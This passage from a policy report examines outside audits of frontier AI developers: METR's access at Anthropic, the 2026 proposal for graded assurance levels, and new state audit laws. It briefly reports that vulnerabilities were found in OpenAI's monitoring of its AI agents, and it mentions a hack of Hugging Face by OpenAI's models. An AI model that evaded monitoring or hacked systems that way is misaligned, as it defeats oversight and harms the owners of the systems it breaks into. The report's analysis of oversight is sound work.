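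METR had access to much better evidence than the FTC's assessors appear to have had, including internal measurements and the people who could explain them. But it mostly had to trust that the records were complete and honest. The assurance levels in a 2026 audit proposal differ partly in how far a checker must take a company's word. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Outsiders would need this information to check a pledge like OpenAI's 20%.

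The public gets METR's conclusions, the evidence Anthropic allows, and a description of what is missing.

METR can publish its criticism, but Anthropic can ignore it without penalty. The amended filing came five days after METR's assessment, which may have had some influence, but Anthropic did not give the assessment as the reason.

### Access at other developers

Other companies have also given METR access to confidential information, though apparently less than Anthropic has. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR studied the danger from AI agents working inside the four companies, and stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR's website also lists Amazon as a partner in pilot assessments.

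OpenAI has since come closest to this kind of outside review. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside the company testing how well it monitored its own AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. METR also investigated the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

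METR described the access Anthropic gave it to R&D data for the speed assessment as "unprecedented", and no other developer appears to have matched it by early December. More may have to try, because the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

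## The 2026 proposal for audits of frontier AI developers

METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed making such outside examinations routine, as they are for company accounts.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had just founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that AVERI accepts free use of frontier developers' models but no cash from them. Its $7.5 million in funding does include money from AI company employees, according to The Decoder. Most of the paper's 47 other authors work at universities, think tanks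 and organisations that test AI, including METR. Some of those organisations could gain work if audits became common.

Under the proposal, outsiders with access to confidential evidence would check a developer's claims about safety and security. They would also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

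A promise not to train on business customers' data fits this list only partly. The security category includes models that leak users' information and theft of customers' data, but a company that trains on files it already holds has not stolen them. A customer who cares about this promise would want the auditor's contract to cover it explicitly.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

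- The auditor tests the main public model while the company uses a riskier one internally.
- The company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the same model behaves differently.
- Each part is safe by itself, but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still help with it when other software makes it work through a long series of steps.
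- The company protects its public service well but leaves the servers that store its model weights exposed.

Auditors would examine the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. Records of hardware use would help them check a promise about training data, because a large block of unexplained computing time could be an undeclared training run.

Examining a whole company can also spread an auditor too thin. Gray thought this had happened with PwC's work at Google. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists for different parts of the work and take responsibility for the result, which should help if the budget is large enough.

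### The four assurance levels

Each audit would state its AI Assurance Level, which tells readers how far the auditor relied on the company's word. The cost estimates are very uncertain:

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | When it might be feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2: moderate | At least several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
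| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Early 2027 at best |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Late 2027 at best |

Suppose a developer says, "We do not train on business customers' data."

At level 1, the auditor can query several versions of a model, see the probabilities it gives to each token, and switch off some safety filters. The company also supplies a few internal documents, interviews with key staff, and signed statements about how it trains its models. The auditor takes those statements largely on trust. To check the promise, the auditor would read the policy and get a signed statement that the company follows it. If customers had planted canaries in their files, the auditor could also use the probabilities to look for them. The auditor could then conclude that the company says it excludes business data and that tests of the model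 found no sign that it had been trained on such data. That would be weak support for the promise, because most tests of this kind miss most of the documents a model was trained on.

Level 2 adds samples of training logs, parts of the training data, records of computing use, reports of past incidents, and interviews across several departments. The auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. The auditor could ask the engineers who assemble the datasets how they exclude business files, then search a sample for any that got through.

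How well random sampling works depends on how many business documents entered the training data. If a faulty filter let in one for every million documents, a random sample of 3 million would have a 95% chance of containing one. If the only breach was one memo from a law firm among a billion documents, the same sample would have a 0.3% chance of containing it. The auditor would also need to draw the sample themselves and have a way to recognise customers' files. They could then conclude that the company's process for excluding business data worked in the datasets they examined.

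At level 3, the auditor sees all the models and training data, monitors the company continuously for years, and can investigate any concern. The auditor could search every declared dataset for business files and compare the company's records of computing use with its hardware. This would rely on proofs of training like the one Choi and colleagues designed. The auditor still trusts that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. The auditor could then conclude that no declared dataset contained business files and that the company had hidden no large training run. But Brundage and colleagues' example of a level 3 finding covers only runs above an agreed size, and fine-tuning a small model on one firm's files could fall well below that size.

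Level 4 is meant to work even if the company tries hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would inspect its buildings without warning, check signed records from its chips, and take some hardware apart to look for tampering. Employees could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. The auditors would trust little beyond well-studied cryptography and their own ability to anticipate new tricks. They could conclude that the company had not trained even a fairly small hidden model on business data, but they would still have to decide whether the promise covers another model's summaries of customers' files.

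Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. They wrote that level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time. Their dates assumed large investments, and late 2027 now looks optimistic for level 4, given Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' later estimate of how long proofs for large training runs will take. So for the next few years, business customers can realistically hope for level 2, which is much better at catching careless developers than dishonest ones.

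### Would it avoid the failures of FTC assessments?

Google chose the seven vague criteria for its privacy assessment. Under the proposal, auditors would set their own measures and decide what counts as a failure. For example, an auditor could fail a developer if any business customer's file appeared in a sample, even if the developer had an excellent written policy. However, nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI, and existing laws contain few. Until someone writes them, auditors will have to rely on developers' policies and their own professional judgement.

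Conflicts of interest over payment are harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues would forbid fees that depend on the result, but they acknowledge that an auditor might still go easy on a client to be hired again. Their main cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

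Accountants often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each one below 15%, and there may not be that many willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary.

An appendix considers other sources of money for audits, including insurers, business customers, an industry levy, and a fund run by a regulator. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits because they pay for the harm they cover, but they would lose nothing from a broken data promise that no customer discovers. A regulator's fund seems better suited to such promises, and it resembles Gray's proposal that the FTC hire the assessors while the companies pay. The paper recommends none of these options, citing limited evidence,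 though it calls for progress by the end of 2026. Its level 3 audits would already require funding from someone other than the audited company.

The proposal does more to keep reports up to date. FTC assessments usually came only every two years. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level after an important change. But developers update their models constantly, and there is no agreed threshold for how large a change must be to count as important.

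The public would still see only a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full version. The auditor would confirm that the summary was fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes about redactions. These checks would have made it harder for Facebook to quote the favourable part of Protiviti's conclusion in 2021 and leave out the rest. Outsiders still could not check the evidence themselves.

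### Auditing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an independent body to supervise auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay more than a government agency, but governments would have the final say over its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation if the work was poor. To limit the influence of AI companies and auditors, many of its board members would come from outside both industries.

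A second firm can check an audit by repeating it with the same access. A repeat audit might have exposed the narrow testing behind PwC's favourable reports on Facebook.

PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found auditors who missed details or followed procedures mechanically, so oversight has exposed bad audits without eliminating them. Brundage and colleagues take this as a warning against box-ticking. They would combine standard evidence requirements with the freedom to investigate anything suspicious, much as companies hire security experts to break into their systems by any route they can find.

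### Capacity, secrecy and cost

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Requiring high-level audits of every developer immediately would overwhelm them. The paper suggests training academics to work part time and pairing specialists with large professional firms. Those firms would bring many experienced staff, but they include PwC and EY, whose attestations for Google and Facebook are the sort of work the proposal is meant to improve on.

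A shortage of outside experts also makes it tempting to let a company's own staff do the checking. US aviation regulators did this with Boeing, which certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In an internal survey of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% said they felt undue pressure from management.

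Companies reasonably worry that auditors will leak secrets, especially if the same firm also audits their competitors. Auditors could work on the company's premises using its equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, and divide the most sensitive material among several people. The paper also suggests using AI to summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. Summaries would work poorly for checking a promise about data use, because the auditor needs to see the files or reliable fingerprints of them.

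Cost is a weaker objection for large developers. A $1 million audit is a small expense for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and several million dollars a year for level 3 is comparable to what X spends to comply with its FTC order.

### The danger of false reassurance

Financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a poor record of catching deliberate deception, yet investors often believe that an audit rules out fraud. Assurance levels are meant to prevent the same misunderstanding about AI audits. A careful reader could see from a level 1 rating that the auditor had relied heavily on the company's statements.

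But a company could advertise that it had passed an independent audit and mention the level in a footnote. Brundage and colleagues make this easier by calling level 1 an audit, though they acknowledge that it would not qualify as one under some other industries' standards. They argue correctly that it is still better than a company assessing itself, but "review" would be a more accurate name and would give companies less to advertise.

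False reassurance would be worse if passing an audit also protected a company in court. The paper warns against giving developers broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits. California considered similar protection in 2025, when the original version of SB 813 offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The version that became law in September 2026 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, which is a sensible answer to an issue the LifeLock case also raised.

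### Pilots, insurers and new laws

METR's work at Anthropic has been the most ambitious since January. For its study of research speed, METR had the kind of access expected at level 2, but it did not assess the company's overall safety. AVERI planned its own pilot audits, though Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute did not intend to become a regular auditor.

Insurers could create demand for audits by charging less to cover audited models. When the paper appeared, some insurers were excluding harm caused by AI from their policies, while others were starting to cover it. The AI Underwriting Company, which employs two of the paper's authors, had proposed a standard that would let insurers take audits into account. Brundage and colleagues urged governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow, because a business that believes its existing policy covers AI has little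 reason to ask for an audit.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting in January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives auditors about a year and a half to prepare.

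| Issue | What Illinois requires |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety, which include following the framework it wrote itself |
| Payment | The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result and neither may have a financial interest in the other |
| Evidence | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking |
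| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain the methods used and sign the report. This is much stronger than California's SB 53, which requires no audit. But the developer still writes much of the standard it has to meet, as Google did. The act concerns catastrophic risk, so an auditor would not have to check a promise about customers' data unless the developer had put it in its framework.

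The developer redacts the report and has to give the state only the redacted version, whereas the FTC received full assessments from Facebook. The act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

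California chose a voluntary system. Under SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency designates expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. By January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending those that lose their independence or do poor work. Fathom, which employs a co-author of the paper, sponsored the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

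A companion law does more to regulate auditors. From January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling audits covered by the law in California, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can investigate misconduct and remove auditors from the register. In 2025, officials estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

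Together, the two laws give California some of the powers Brundage and colleagues wanted for their overseer, though neither requires the state to repeat audits to check their quality. Lawmakers also dropped a rule that would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so they could apparently apply once it ends.

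Other states have considered licensing verifiers. Ohio's *House Bill 628* and Minnesota's *HF4544*, as described by track.mn, would do so. The Virginia General Assembly also considered licensing, but the act it passed ordered a study of the idea, due in November 2026.

Draft federal legislation that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June would require large developers to be audited twice a year by state-licensed verifiers, according to Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?*.
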